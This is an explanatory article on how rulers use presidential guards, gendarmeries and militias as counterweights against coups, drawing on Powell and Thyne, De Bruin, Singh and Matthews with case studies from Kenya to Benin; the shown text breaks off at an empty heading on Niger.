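# Presidential Guards, Militias and Other Counterweights Against Coups

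## What a coup is and what counts as a counterweight

Counterbalancing is the practice of keeping armed forces outside the regular military's command so that they can stop its officers from taking over the government. The regular military here means the army, navy and air force under the ordinary chain of command, and a force kept to oppose it is called a counterweight. Rulers have used palace guards, militarised police, tribal levies and party militias as counterweights. Recent discussions have applied the same idea to armed machines run by AI systems, which would have no officers for a plotter to win over. Much of the disagreement over whether counterweights work comes from differences in what people count as a coup and which forces they count as counterweights.

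### Coup attempts and what they are not

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive.

A coup has to target the chief executive. When a group of Nepalese police rose against their officers over bad food rations, that was a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. The people making the attempt also have to come from inside the state. This rules out rebellions and civil wars, since insurgents need no ties to the government. It also rules out popular uprisings. The South Korean students who rioted in March 1960 helped bring about President Rhee's resignation, but nobody within his government tried to seize power. Foreign invasions don't count either. Powell and Thyne leave the fall of Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979 out of their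 list because Tanzanian troops drove him out. They include the overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA was heavily involved.

By definition, a coup attempt must be illegal, but it need not be violent, and most are bloodless. In 2008 a Thai general publicly advised his prime minister to step down, but this was not a coup attempt because such pressure is lawful. Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups, in which a leader already in office takes powers that the constitution does not give him. They exclude plots and rumours too, partly because governments have good reason to invent them as a pretext for arresting opponents.

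These exclusions change the numbers a great deal. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged events from fourteen earlier lists of coups against news archives and histories, and could confirm 450. Among the rest, 153 were fighting by insurgents, 43 were popular protests and 167 involved no open move against the ruler; for another 171, they could not establish that anything had happened. Counts for a single country can vary as much. *How to Seize a Country*, Time's late-1960s review of a handbook on coups, counted eight successful coups in Syria since 1949. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts fifteen from 1949 to 1970. The extra year or two cannot plausibly account for the difference.

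Powell and Thyne call a coup attempt successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The alternative is to ask whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but coup leaders rarely state their aims honestly.

### How a coup runs

The classic account of coups is *Coup d'État*, a how-to manual that the strategist Edward Luttwak published in 1968 and revised in 2016. Its central idea, which Quinlivan quotes, is that a coup begins with "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus". The plotters then use that segment to cut the government off from everything else it controls. They can do this with a few units in a few hours, without defeating the army, as long as most of the army does nothing.

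The organisers of a coup first recruit officers who command troops in or near the capital. They have to keep the circle small because any recruit might inform on them. Then, often before dawn, their units move to seize a few places: the ruler's residence, the broadcasting stations, army headquarters, the airport, and perhaps the parliament and the main bridges. The airport and bridges matter because troops loyal to the government have to come in by air or by road. Other sites matter because people judge who is in control by who holds them.

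Plotters announce the coup as soon as they control a transmitter. They nearly always say the change of government is complete, whatever is happening in the streets, because they want the rest of the armed forces to believe it. Most of the armed forces have joined neither side at that point, and their commanders are waiting in barracks, trying to work out who will win. Each commander wants to be on the winning side, which will be whichever side most of the others join. Political scientists call this a coordination problem. It may take an hour or several days to resolve, and plotters have less control over this period than over any other part of the coup.

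The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow went through all of these stages and failed at the last. Senior Soviet officials confined President Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, sent tanks into the city, announced on state television that an emergency committee had taken charge, and then waited. Some tank crews went over to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, the commanders of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the building he was in, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Coup attempts by civilians can fail for the same reason. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, failed in his bid for power in 1962 because he could not win enough support in the military.

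### Counterbalancing among the other precautions

Coup-proofing is anything a ruler does to make a coup less likely to be tried or to succeed. Most of it works on the officers themselves:

- Purges remove officers whom the ruler suspects, as President Erdoğan did in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016.
- Rotation moves commanders from post to post before they can build a personal following in any one unit.
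- High pay and privileges give officers more to lose if a coup fails, and less to complain about in the first place.
- Recruitment from the ruler's own family, tribe, sect or region fills the key posts with people who would probably fall with him. Saddam Hussein of Iraq picked men with the help of party files that recorded each member's tribal connections.

Rulers also set up several security agencies that spy on the officers and on one another. Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, lists these agencies as one of five features of coup-proofing he found in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The other four are the use of family, ethnic and religious loyalties, a second armed force, encouragement of technical skill in the regular army, and money to pay for all of this.

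A ruler who counterbalances expects some officers to plot a coup and keeps a second armed force to fight them, whereas the other measures are meant to leave officers without the wish or the opportunity to plot. The ruler can therefore keep a large regular army for use abroad while worrying somewhat less about it at home, which Quinlivan counts among the attractions of counterbalancing.

### Two tests for a counterweight

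Some writers use "counterbalancing" for any division of the security services, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) describes it as fragmenting the coercive apparatus. That definition is too broad for counting counterweights, because it would include a country with nine rival intelligence offices but no troops outside the army to defend the palace against it.

The narrower usage comes mainly from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In an interview about her book *How to Prevent Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2021) described counterweights as presidential guards, militarised police and other security forces "outside of military command". A chief of the general staff who joins a plot must therefore be unable to order the force to stand down. The force must also be close enough to intervene. As De Bruin describes it, her data project looks for independent forces stationed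 near the centres of power that coups target. A border police regiment three days' drive from the capital would not qualify, however independent it was, because it could not arrive in time.

Quinlivan's definition is stricter. His parallel military must be big enough, loyal enough and close enough to engage disloyal troops around the regime's critical points, though it need not match the regular army in size or be able to win a civil war against it. It should report to the ruler outside the defence ministry, carry the same kind of equipment as the army, and believe it can face army units. But if a force counts as a counterweight only when it is strong and loyal, the finding that counterweights defeat coups follows largely from the definition. De Bruin's criteria can be observed before any coup happens, so they are better for testing whether the forces work.

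A presidential guard, a unit that protects the ruler's person and seat and answers to the ruler directly, usually passes both tests. Iraq's Republican Guard began as a small formation in the capital, which Saddam restaffed with party members and men from his home town. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the Guard was only an oversized brigade, and he held it back. He later sent it to help take the city of Khorramshahr, but the Guard needed access to the capital to do its main job, and even while it was joining the war a detachment went home to protect the regime. By 1986 the Guard had about seven brigades, and by the late 1990s it had six divisions against the regular army's eighteen. At that size it was a parallel army, a counterweight with enough troops and heavy weapons to fight as an army in its own right.

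Gendarmeries are police forces with the organisation and weapons of soldiers. Ivory Coast's has its own commander, is not under the army's general staff, and keeps a large barracks in Abidjan, the country's main city. It therefore meets both criteria for a counterweight, though it would not meet Quinlivan's standard, because it shares a defence ministry with the army. When rebel soldiers attacked Abidjan in September 2002, gendarmes were among those who fought them off. It is uncertain how far this example generalises, because the Ivorian army had few heavy weapons. The sociologist Morris Janowitz predicted that paramilitary police would come to balance armies, but Quinlivan replies that this has not happened where the army has heavy weapons.

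Party militias, armed civilians organised by a ruling party or movement, tend to be independent of the army but weak in nearly every other respect. Iraq's Popular Army may have reached 650,000 members during the war with Iran, but it had little training and few supporting weapons, and its units frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked. Haiti's Tonton Macoutes were a more serious force politically, if not militarily. President François Duvalier built them up after a handful of exiled officers and American adventurers seized the barracks beside his palace in July 1958. He had hardly any party, so the militia served as his movement. It passes both tests because it answered to him rather than the generals and had men in the capital as well as the villages.

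The Macoutes also informed on his opponents and murdered them, as a secret police force would. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, distinguish secret police from militias and paramilitaries, and the distinction is useful for studying coups. A secret police force is normally independent of the army and has its offices in the capital, but it helps during the plot, when it may find and arrest the plotters. Once tanks are moving, an agency of informers and interrogators can do little unless it also has troops, as some do. East Germany's Stasi had a motorised guards regiment in Berlin, about 11,000 strong by the 1980s, which would count as a counterweight even though the rest of the Stasi would not.

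### Hard cases

The soldiers in bearskins outside Buckingham Palace have excellent access to the palace, but they aren't a counterweight because they belong to ordinary regiments of the British army. A ceremonial guard could count as one if it had working rifles and ammunition and was under the ruler's own orders.

An elite unit inside the army usually does not count as a counterweight, for the same reason that the British guards do not. A paratroop brigade may be better trained and better paid than the rest of the army, and favoured by the ruler, but it takes its orders from the general staff. The organisation chart can be misleading, however. Quinlivan's table of parallel forces includes Saudi Arabia's Royal Guard Regiment, which he marks as part of the army. A unit that in practice takes its orders from the palace should probably count even if it formally belongs to the army, but coders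 then have to know who actually commands it, and in closed regimes they often have to guess.

It seems right to treat a foreign garrison as an ally rather than a counterweight, because a ruler cannot count on troops that another government may keep in their barracks. Foreign troops are outside the local chain of command, often have a base near the capital and have no obvious interest in governing the country, all of which would suit a counterweight. French soldiers reversed a coup in Gabon in 1964 and put President Léon M'ba back in office. But the French government made that decision, and in December 1999 it did not use its troops stationed in Abidjan to save President Bédié of Ivory Coast from his own soldiers.

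Chile under Augusto Pinochet had many armed organisations but, on these tests, no counterweight. After the coup of 1973 the military government moved the Carabineros, the national police, from the interior ministry to the defence ministry. This resembled the Ivorian arrangement, except that in Chile the ruling officers also ran the defence establishment. The DINA, the secret police that the regime established in 1974, is harder to classify because its chief reported to Pinochet personally. But the chief was a serving army colonel, and Pinochet was commander-in-chief of the army as well as head of state. Because Pinochet held both posts, answering to the ruler also meant answering to the army's commander, and the test of independence cannot distinguish the two.

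### From a plotter's handbook to a field of study

Luttwak ostensibly wrote *Coup d'Etat* for people planning a coup. Kirkus Reviews called it a highly sophisticated analysis and noted that it drew on more than 300 attempts in 70 countries since 1945. In his foreword, S. E. Finer, a British scholar of military politics, pointed out that defenders of governments could also use the book to prepare for the kind of coups it describes. Thirty years later, Quinlivan thought they might have done so. Luttwak had described Iraq and Syria as two of the world's most coup-prone states, yet by 1999 Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad had each held power for decades despite military defeat.

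Quinlivan's article explained that change and listed the measures that make up coup-proofing. He credited the list to Donald Horowitz, who had written in 1985 about preventing coups in ethnically divided countries. Horowitz's advice in turn resembled the way colonial powers had recruited their local troops. Quinlivan added a close description of three regimes that used all of these measures at once. All three had survived, so the article cannot show whether their guards saved them, or whether rulers with similar guards fell elsewhere.

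Later researchers looked for the missing cases. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, borrows the phrase "mutually suspicious" from a 2003 article by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer to describe military organisations that rulers build up to check each other, and cites several studies in which such measures lowered the risk of coups. De Bruin explicitly raised the complaint about survivors and also collected evidence on failures. Using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports, she recorded who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, and where it was stationed. Her book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups or insurrections, and she finds that these coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterweights.

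## How a small loyal force can stop a larger army

Presidential guards and militias are usually smaller and more lightly armed than the regular army, and a guard regiment would probably lose a long fight against it. But the regiment rarely has to fight one, because most soldiers take no part in a coup attempt until they think they know how it will end. In the October 1989 revolt against General Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, the company behind the revolt had fewer than 200 soldiers in an army of about 6,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurrection in Panama*.

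The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin found only a weak correlation between the strength of a country's military and the success of coups there. She also found only a weak correlation between military strength and counterbalancing, so it is unlikely that counterweights only seem effective because the rulers who build them have weak armies. If military strength doesn't decide most coups, a small force may be able to affect the outcome by other means.

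### Officers join the side they expect to win

The best-known account of what settles coups is *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that coups are coordination games, in which each person has a reason to do whatever he expects the others to do. He argues against two common views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side and that it is a kind of election won by the more popular side. He collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups.

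His model is the battle of the sexes, a standard puzzle from game theory in which a couple prefer different outings, but each would rather go along with the other's choice than go out alone. Officers in a coup may likewise disagree about the ruler, but most of them would rather accept the outcome they like less than shoot at other soldiers or stand trial with the losers. An officer who despises the plotters may therefore join them if he expects everyone else to, and one who sympathises with them may stay in barracks if he expects nobody else to move. When enough officers share the same expectation, they make it come true by acting on it.

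The plotters' main task is to shape expectations. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected. Radio and television suit this better than private telephone calls, because a commander who hears a broadcast knows that the other commanders have probably heard it too. Singh's theory also helps to explain why most coups shed little blood. His interviewees told him that officers are reluctant to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, so once one side seems to have won, the others tend to give up.

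Some cases are hard to square with this theory. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz points out that the Turkish plotters of 2016 took over the state broadcaster, the news channel CNN Turk and the newspaper Hürriyet, and still lost. She also discusses a 1967 attempt in Ghana, which Singh presents as a near success for plotters who controlled the flow of information. It failed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz argues that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

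Singh can reply that it matters what the broadcast says and whether anyone contradicts it. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, he credited the defeat of the 1981 coup in Spain to King Juan Carlos, who went on television in military uniform to oppose it. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can describe almost any failed coup afterwards as a failure of messaging. Some soldiers, like the Ghanaian officers, also act before they know who is winning. A ruler who counterbalances tries to keep such soldiers near the palace.

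### What a counterweight changes

De Bruin accepts that plotters face a coordination problem and examines how it changes when some of the armed men in the capital belong to a separate organisation. The first effect is on recruitment before the coup. In a unified army, commanders meet regularly on ordinary business, so a plotter can sound out his colleagues without attracting attention. If enough of them agree, he may be able to announce that he has taken power without any visible troop movements. The leaders of separate forces rarely meet, so a colonel who suddenly asks to talk privately with the commander of the presidential guard takes a serious risk. He may instead go ahead without the commander's agreement and hope for his support later.

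Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa, define counterbalancing as a strategy for making it harder for plotters to coordinate. De Bruin focuses more on what happens once the coup is under way.

By then the guard's officers have to decide whether to fight. A new government will still need an army, but it has much less need of the old ruler's guard and some reason to fear it, because the ousted ruler might use it to stage a rebellion. The plotters can promise to keep the guard as it is, but its officers know that nobody can enforce that promise once the plotters are in power with the army behind them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: the plotters may mean what they offer, but they cannot make the offer believable. Guard officers who expect to lose their posts, or worse, therefore have a reason to resist even when the coup has a fair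 chance of succeeding.

Their resistance then affects officers outside the guard. The plotters have told the country that the change of government is complete, and gunfire at the palace is evidence that it isn't. Commanders who were about to declare for the new government may wait another few hours, and some may decide to help the ruler. The guard can have this effect without defeating anyone if it keeps fighting long enough for the rest of the army to notice. Resistance also means that plotters' soldiers who expected to guard a radio station may have to kill other soldiers to hold it, which Singh's interviewees said they wanted to avoid.

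### An invented example

De Bruin makes this argument in words. Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, wrote in a review of her book that he would have liked formal notation for the costs, benefits and probabilities. The example below, including its numbers, is invented. It shows how a guard officer and an army officer facing the same coup can make different choices.

Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds. Each officer can resist the coup or stand aside, with these payoffs:

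| Choice | If the coup fails | If the coup succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Resist (either officer) | 1 | −2 |
| Stand aside (army officer) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stand aside (guard officer) | 0 | −1 |

If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, an officer who resists can expect (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p. An army officer who stands aside gets 0.8 whoever wins, because both sides will want him afterwards. He therefore resists only if 1 − 3p is greater than 0.8, which means he must believe the coup has less than about a 7% chance of succeeding.

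If the coup fails, the guard officer gets nothing for standing aside, because the ruler expected his guard to defend him. If it succeeds, he loses his position, for a payoff of −1. Standing aside is therefore worth −p to him on average, and he resists if 1 − 3p is greater than −p, which is true when p is below 0.5. He and the army officer get the same payoffs for resisting. They differ only in what happens to them if they stand aside, not in courage or fondness for the ruler.

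If everyone puts p at 0.3 at dawn, resisting is worth 0.1 to either officer. Not resisting is worth 0.8 to the army officer, who stays in barracks, and −0.3 to the guard officer, who fights. If news of the fighting lowers everyone's estimate of p to 0.05, resisting becomes worth 0.85, and the army officer does slightly better by resisting too. Without the guard, nobody would have resisted at 0.3, and the lack of resistance would have raised p. A small force can change the result because p depends partly on who is seen to be fighting.

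The example leaves out a third choice, joining the coup, and treats all army officers as alike. Different payoffs would also change the thresholds of 0.07 and 0.5. The gap between them comes partly from assuming that a successful coup threatens the guard but not the army officer's position, and partly from assuming that a ruler who survives will blame his guard, but not the army, for doing nothing. De Bruin's argument depends on the threat to the guard, which needs to be supported by evidence from real coups.

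### Sixteen coup attempts

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) looked for such evidence in case studies of sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. Including successful coups let De Bruin check whether guards had resisted in those too. Sixteen cases are far too few to show how often counterweights work, even though only a quarter of these attempts succeeded, compared with nearly half of all coup attempts. De Bruin used separate statistical tests for that question and used the case studies to trace how each attempt ended.

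The two main channels should leave different evidence. If separate forces stop coups by making it hard to recruit, the record should show plotters running into trouble before any troops move. They would have approached the guard's officers and been refused, or not dared to approach them and so acted with too few troops. If the commitment problem explains the effect, the record should show guard officers who could have stood aside once troops were moving but chose to fight, preferably with some sign that they feared for their future under a new government.

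De Bruin found that the commitment problem, including the threat of resistance, did much more to stop coups than the coordination problem. This may be because a coup needs only a small part of the armed forces to begin, so plotters who cannot safely recruit the guard can leave it out. But doing so leaves an armed force in the capital that has made no deal with them and has reason to expect harsh treatment if they win.

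Case studies of coup attempts, however, are likely to understate the recruiting problem. If a colonel abandons his plot because he cannot win over anyone in the guard, there is no coup attempt to study. The best check is whether rulers with counterweights face fewer attempts, and De Bruin's statistics show no such drop. This supports her view, but not conclusively, because new counterweights may also provoke some attempts, which would offset the ones they prevent.

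It is also hard to establish why guards resist. An officer who fears that the new government will disband his unit behaves much like one who is fond of the ruler or comes from the same village. Emily VanMeter, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, suggests that rapport with the leader or with other forces might matter a great deal and that De Bruin's framework does not fully explore it. A guard's decision to fight is good evidence that it had some motive to resist, but weaker evidence for the particular motive in the theory, unless the officers left a record of what they expected to happen to them.

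### Kenya, Panama and Morocco

De Bruin's book looks more closely at Daniel arap Moi of Kenya, King Hassan II of Morocco and Noriega of Panama. She concludes that counterbalancing affected the outcome in all three countries.

On Sunday 1 August 1982, junior officers and enlisted members of Kenya's air force tried to seize power. UCDP's *Kenya* records that they took a radio station and the air force base at Embakasi, outside Nairobi, and announced that they were taking over. According to The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya*, they also said on air that the country's airports and borders had closed, ordered the release of political detainees, and accused the government of corruption and repression. Many students at the University of Nairobi came out in support, but most Kenyans waited.

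Moi was at his farm in the Rift Valley, protected by his escort unit, and the rebels made little effort to capture him. According to Horsby's account in Kenya's *Standard* newspaper, when news of the coup arrived, Moi's guards hid him in a maize plantation and sent a trusted police officer to the nearby army barracks at Lanet to find out which side the troops there were on. The air force rebels had expected support, but neither the troops at Lanet nor the rest of the army had joined them. Nor had the General Service Unit, a paramilitary force that the government used against political and civil disturbances. The attempt was over within the day. The Christian Science Monitor's *Most of Kenyan Air Force arrested in coup attempt* reported that about 2,000 of the air force's roughly 2,500 men were soon in custody.

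The trip to Lanet illustrates Singh's coordination problem, because even the president had to send someone to ask. The General Service Unit's contribution is harder to judge. Its officers had something to lose if the air force took power, which fits De Bruin's account, but the army also stayed loyal, and its soldiers helped defeat the rebels. Many of the rebels were also drunk, and they were junior; Singh found that coups from the lower ranks fail far more often than coups from the top. Given these weaknesses, p may have been low enough for army officers to resist without any example from a counterweight.

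In October 1989, men from a lightly armed company based at the Panamanian army's headquarters rose against the country's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, under an officer named Giraldi. Battalion 2000 defeated them. The government had set up the battalion earlier in the decade to guard the Panama Canal once the country took control of it, and it had some armoured vehicles in an army with few heavy weapons. Within a few hours of the first shots, reporters saw its troops come back into Panama City and surround the headquarters. The Los Angeles Times judged that a coup was unlikely to succeed as long as the battalion's officers stayed loyal to Noriega.

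Battalion 2000's success against the rebels fits the argument about size well, because one unit of moderate strength could reach them before the rest of the army had to choose a side. But the battalion is a doubtful example of a counterweight, because Noriega ruled as commander of the armed forces. Its officers therefore answered to one man as both ruler and military commander, much as Pinochet's did in Chile. The case shows that a ruler benefits from a strong unit that the plotters have not recruited, but it is weaker evidence on whether that unit has to stand outside the army.

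Hassan II survived two coup attempts by his own military in thirteen months. In July 1971, officers led army cadets in an attack on his seaside palace at Skhirat during his birthday party, and the rebels also captured the radio station in Rabat and announced that the king was dead. In August 1972, air force jets fired on the airliner bringing him home from France. Loyal forces regained control both times. In Singh's terms, the 1971 announcement was about the strongest claim the plotters could make, since nobody has much reason to fight for a dead king, but Hassan could disprove it by appearing. He came close to being killed in both attempts, so it is hard to separate the effect of his counterweights from that of luck.

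### When guards join the winner

Guard officers want to be on the winning side as much as other officers do, and De Bruin's argument allows for this. It implies that guards will resist coups whose outcome is uncertain, but it implies much less about coups that look certain to succeed. In the invented example, a guard officer who puts p at 0.6 expects −0.8 from resisting and −0.6 from standing aside, so he loses less by standing aside. Plotters who can convince the guard that the outcome is settled before it begins to fight may therefore face no resistance, which gives them a strong reason to move quickly and to exaggerate their chances.

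The ruler's whereabouts matter for a similar reason. The payoff of 1 for successful resistance depends on somebody being there afterwards to hand out the rewards. Guard officers have less reason to expect a reward when the ruler is dead, captured or far away. In February 1966 the plotters in Ghana waited until President Kwame Nkrumah had left for Vietnam and his chief of defence staff was in Addis Ababa, then sent troops towards the capital, Accra. The troops quickly took the presidential palace, although Nkrumah had a guard regiment.

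Ghana's police also took part in that coup, even though they were a separate organisation from the army. *How to Prevent Coups* (De Bruin 2020) describes the plotters as a coalition of army and police officers, many of whom had ethnic ties to one another. A police commissioner, John Harlley, gave a speech explaining why they had acted. The commitment problem is most serious for a force whose leaders are not part of the plot, because officers who help to plan a coup expect to be in the new government and don't have to rely on its promises. Shared ethnic ties may also have made it easier for the army and police officers to trust each other.

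Outsiders may sometimes believe the plotters' promises too. A new ruler who distrusts the army could have a use for the old ruler's guard, and officers with scarce skills may think they are hard to replace. Suppose the guard officer in the example fully believed that he would be treated like an army officer after a successful coup, so that standing aside would then be worth 0.8 to him instead of −1. He would resist only if 1 − 3p was greater than 0.8p, so p would have to be below about 0.26 instead of 0.5. That threshold is still well above the army officer's 0.07, because a guard officer who did nothing would have to explain himself to the ruler if the coup failed.

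## Defending the ruler when the palace is attacked

A presidential guard's narrowest job is to keep the ruler free and able to give orders during the first few hours of a coup attempt. It can do this even if the plotters hold most of the capital, because it only has to keep them out of one building. A ruler who stays free can telephone garrisons, speak on the radio, ask a foreign government for help and promise rewards to whoever comes. Keeping him free also prevents the plotters from showing him on television as their captive.

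In August 2020, soldiers in Mali seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, who then announced his resignation on state television and asked his audience whether he really had a choice. Capturing the ruler can also discourage other counterweights from fighting. When army plotters arrested Donald Reid Cabral, the head of the Dominican government, in April 1965, most of the armed forces waited to see what would happen. The National Police was supposed to balance the army, but its men either joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowd.

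### What capture does to a coup's chances

Luttwak's handbook advised plotters to send a special squad for the ruler before doing anything else. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, tested whether this advice was sound and whether a presidential guard hinders such a squad. He began with Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts and removed a few self-coups, leaving 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. He then used news reports, biographies and histories to work out what had happened to the ruler in each attempt.

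Matthews counted a ruler as captured if the plotters detained him at any point, even if he later escaped, because they had already had the chance to show him off and isolate him from his commanders. He also counted rulers who died in detention. He did not count rulers whom the plotters surrounded but never reached, because a besieged ruler can still give orders. His data on guards come from De Bruin and follow her criteria for a counterweight.

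| Estimated chance | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| That the coup succeeds, without or with the ruler's capture | 25% | 84% |
| That plotters capture the ruler, without or with a presidential guard | 56% | 28% |
| The same, when a general leads the coup | 69% | 39% |

A guard therefore roughly halves the chance that the ruler is captured. Generals capture the ruler more often than junior officers do, but a guard makes a large difference even against generals (last row).

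Combining the first two rows gives a rough idea of how much a guard helps a ruler. The chance that a coup succeeds would be about 58% without a guard (0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25) and about 42% with one (0.28 × 0.84 + 0.72 × 0.25). Matthews does not report this estimate. It assumes that capture causes success and that guards affect the outcome only by preventing capture, and both assumptions are doubtful.

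The gap between the 25% and 84% success rates probably overstates how much plotters gain by capturing the ruler, because Matthews's coding doesn't distinguish between two kinds of capture. Some rulers are captured early and lose power because of it. Others have already lost when soldiers come to arrest them, perhaps because the whole army has changed sides.

Matthews's estimates for guards also leave out coup attempts that the guard itself had helped to plan and attempts made while the ruler was abroad. Both exclusions suit his question, which is whether a guard can protect a ruler who is in the country. But a ruler deciding whether to create a guard doesn't know that it will stay out of plots, so the 28% figure is too favourable for him to rely on. The data also record only whether a guard existed, not how large or well armed it was.

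Guards might also deter plotters who think they have little chance of reaching the ruler, which would make the attempts that do go ahead unusual. Matthews tried to correct for this with a model that first predicts whether anyone attempts a coup. His main results held up in this and nearly all of his other checks. However, the total number of counterweights had no statistically significant effect on whether plotters captured the ruler. He suggests that having the right force in the right place matters more than having many forces, although gaps in the data on counterweights reduced the number of cases he could use.

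Two of his examples show why it matters where a counterweight is stationed. In November 1960, rebel officers in South Vietnam took the broadcasting stations, army headquarters and the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard kept them out of his palace. Diem's staff called for help from two infantry divisions outside Saigon, which arrived and surrounded the rebels. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a much bigger counterweight, a militia of 30,000, but no presidential guard. In August 1975, rebel soldiers besieged the militia in its stations while a squad went to Mujib's house and killed him.

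### Attacks in the Gambia, Congo and Guinea-Bissau

Matthews's data stop in 2017, and percentages give little detail about what happens during an attack on a palace. Five attacks in three African countries since 2011 provide more, although it is disputed whether some of them were coup attempts.

Before dawn on 30 December 2014, about ten men attacked State House, the president's seat in the Gambian capital, Banjul. Most were exiles who had come from the United States and Europe. Their leader, Lamin Sanneh, had once commanded the presidential guard, which may be why he thought it would give way. One survivor, Papa Faal, later told the FBI that the group had expected many of the guards to run or surrender. Instead, guards in the towers opened fire, and the assault quickly collapsed. Sanneh and at least two other attackers died. The guards defended State House even though President Yahya Jammeh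 was abroad. It is debatable whether this was a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, since most of the attackers no longer held any position in the Gambian state.

Several dozen armed men attacked President Joseph Kabila's residence and an army base in Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of Congo, on 27 February 2011. The Republican Guard, a force of many thousands, stopped them at a roadblock near the residence after a short gunfight. Officials first counted seven dead attackers, and later counts rose to about nineteen dead on both sides. The government called it a coup attempt and linked it to exiles in neighbouring Congo-Brazzaville. Its opponents were suspicious, partly because an election was due that November. The attackers were far too few to get past the guard, and no army unit supported them.

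On 19 May 2024, Christian Malanga, an exiled politician who lived in the United States, led about fifty men to the Kinshasa house of Vital Kamerhe, a senior ally of President Félix Tshisekedi. Two policemen died defending it. The attackers then entered the grounds of the Palais de la Nation, which holds the president's offices. Malanga broadcast from there over the internet while his men displayed the flag of Zaire, the country's name under an earlier ruler. Within a few hours, security forces had retaken the site, killed Malanga and a few of his followers, and arrested most of the others.

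The guard did not keep Malanga out, but this made little difference because Tshisekedi was somewhere else. Malanga got into the building and made a broadcast, but he did not have the president or the support of any battalion, and there is no sign that any commander believed him. It is hard to call this a coup attempt in the usual sense, since he was a civilian living abroad and his known associates included his son and his son's friend. Some Congolese have asked how he got so far without inside help. If he had such help, the event would look more like a coup.

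The attack in Guinea-Bissau on 1 February 2022 comes closest to the situation that guards exist for. Gunmen attacked the government palace in Bissau while President Umaro Sissoco Embaló was inside with his prime minister and cabinet. Embaló later said he and his bodyguards were under heavy fire for five hours. The government said eleven people died. Embaló also said that no garrison joined the attackers, and he blamed people connected with the drug trade. Some of his opponents doubted this story. If it is roughly right, the guards won because they held out and the rest of the army did not help the attackers.

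The presidential guard fought the National Guard, a force under the interior ministry, in Bissau on the night of 30 November 2023 and the next morning, though neither side attacked the palace. Members of the National Guard had gone to a police building, freed the finance minister and another official, whom prosecutors were questioning about a withdrawal of public money, and taken them to their own barracks. The presidential guard attacked the barracks, recovered the officials and arrested the National Guard's commander. At least two people died. The presidential guard was probably the stronger side, and the army did not come to the National Guard's aid.

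Embaló was at a climate conference in Dubai at the time. He returned, called the affair an attempted coup, and dissolved the opposition-controlled parliament. His opponents said he had used a quarrel over two prisoners as a pretext. Their account fits the public facts better, since nobody is known to have announced a change of government or moved against the presidency.

The February 2022 attack is the only one of the five in which the ruler was clearly inside the building while attackers were shooting at it. None of the five involved a large part of the army. They are fair evidence that guards can repel raids by small groups, but weak evidence about how the same guards would do against an armoured brigade.

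Embaló lost power two years later without a battle for the palace. On 26 November 2025, the day before presidential election results were due, gunfire broke out near the palace and the electoral commission in Bissau. Officers then declared that they had taken control. Denis N'Canha, the head of the president's own military household, read their statement. Embaló told journalists by telephone that soldiers had deposed him, and he was soon allowed to leave for Senegal. General Horta N'Tam became transitional president the day after the coup.

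This coup, too, may not have been genuine. The main opposition candidate accused Embaló of arranging it to avoid losing the election, and Nigeria's former president Goodluck Jonathan, who was there as an observer, called it a "ceremonial coup". It is odd that a deposed president could give interviews by telephone, but that doesn't prove he was involved. The officers who took over kept power, so even if the coup was staged at first, it became real.

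### Benin, December 2025

Benin's president, Patrice Talon, faced a more serious attack on 7 December 2025. Soldiers calling themselves the Military Committee for Refoundation appeared on state television, and plotters clashed with the Republican Guard at Talon's residence in Cotonou early that day. The government reported casualties on both sides but gave no total (Vanguard, 2025). The dead included the wife of the president's military chief of staff. The plotters also abducted the head of the army and the chief of staff of the National Guard, who eventually went free in a town more than 350 km away.

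The guard kept the plotters from reaching President Talon. The army then surrounded their base at Togbin, and aircraft bombed it. Benin's government said that Nigeria's armed forces and the West African bloc, ECOWAS, had helped with the strikes. ECOWAS also sent soldiers from four countries. The government said that the operation at the base killed nobody and that the last attackers fled.

By this account, the guard kept the president from being captured before foreign help made much difference. Nigeria's aircraft then shortened the army's effort to deal with the armed plotters, who had not given up. The army had already surrounded the base and might have retaken it without the aircraft, but Beninese soldiers would have had to attack other Beninese soldiers on the ground, probably with more deaths. Other units would also have had more time to reconsider their loyalties. The account comes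 from the government that won, which had an interest in describing the plotters as a small and isolated group.

### Niger, August 2026

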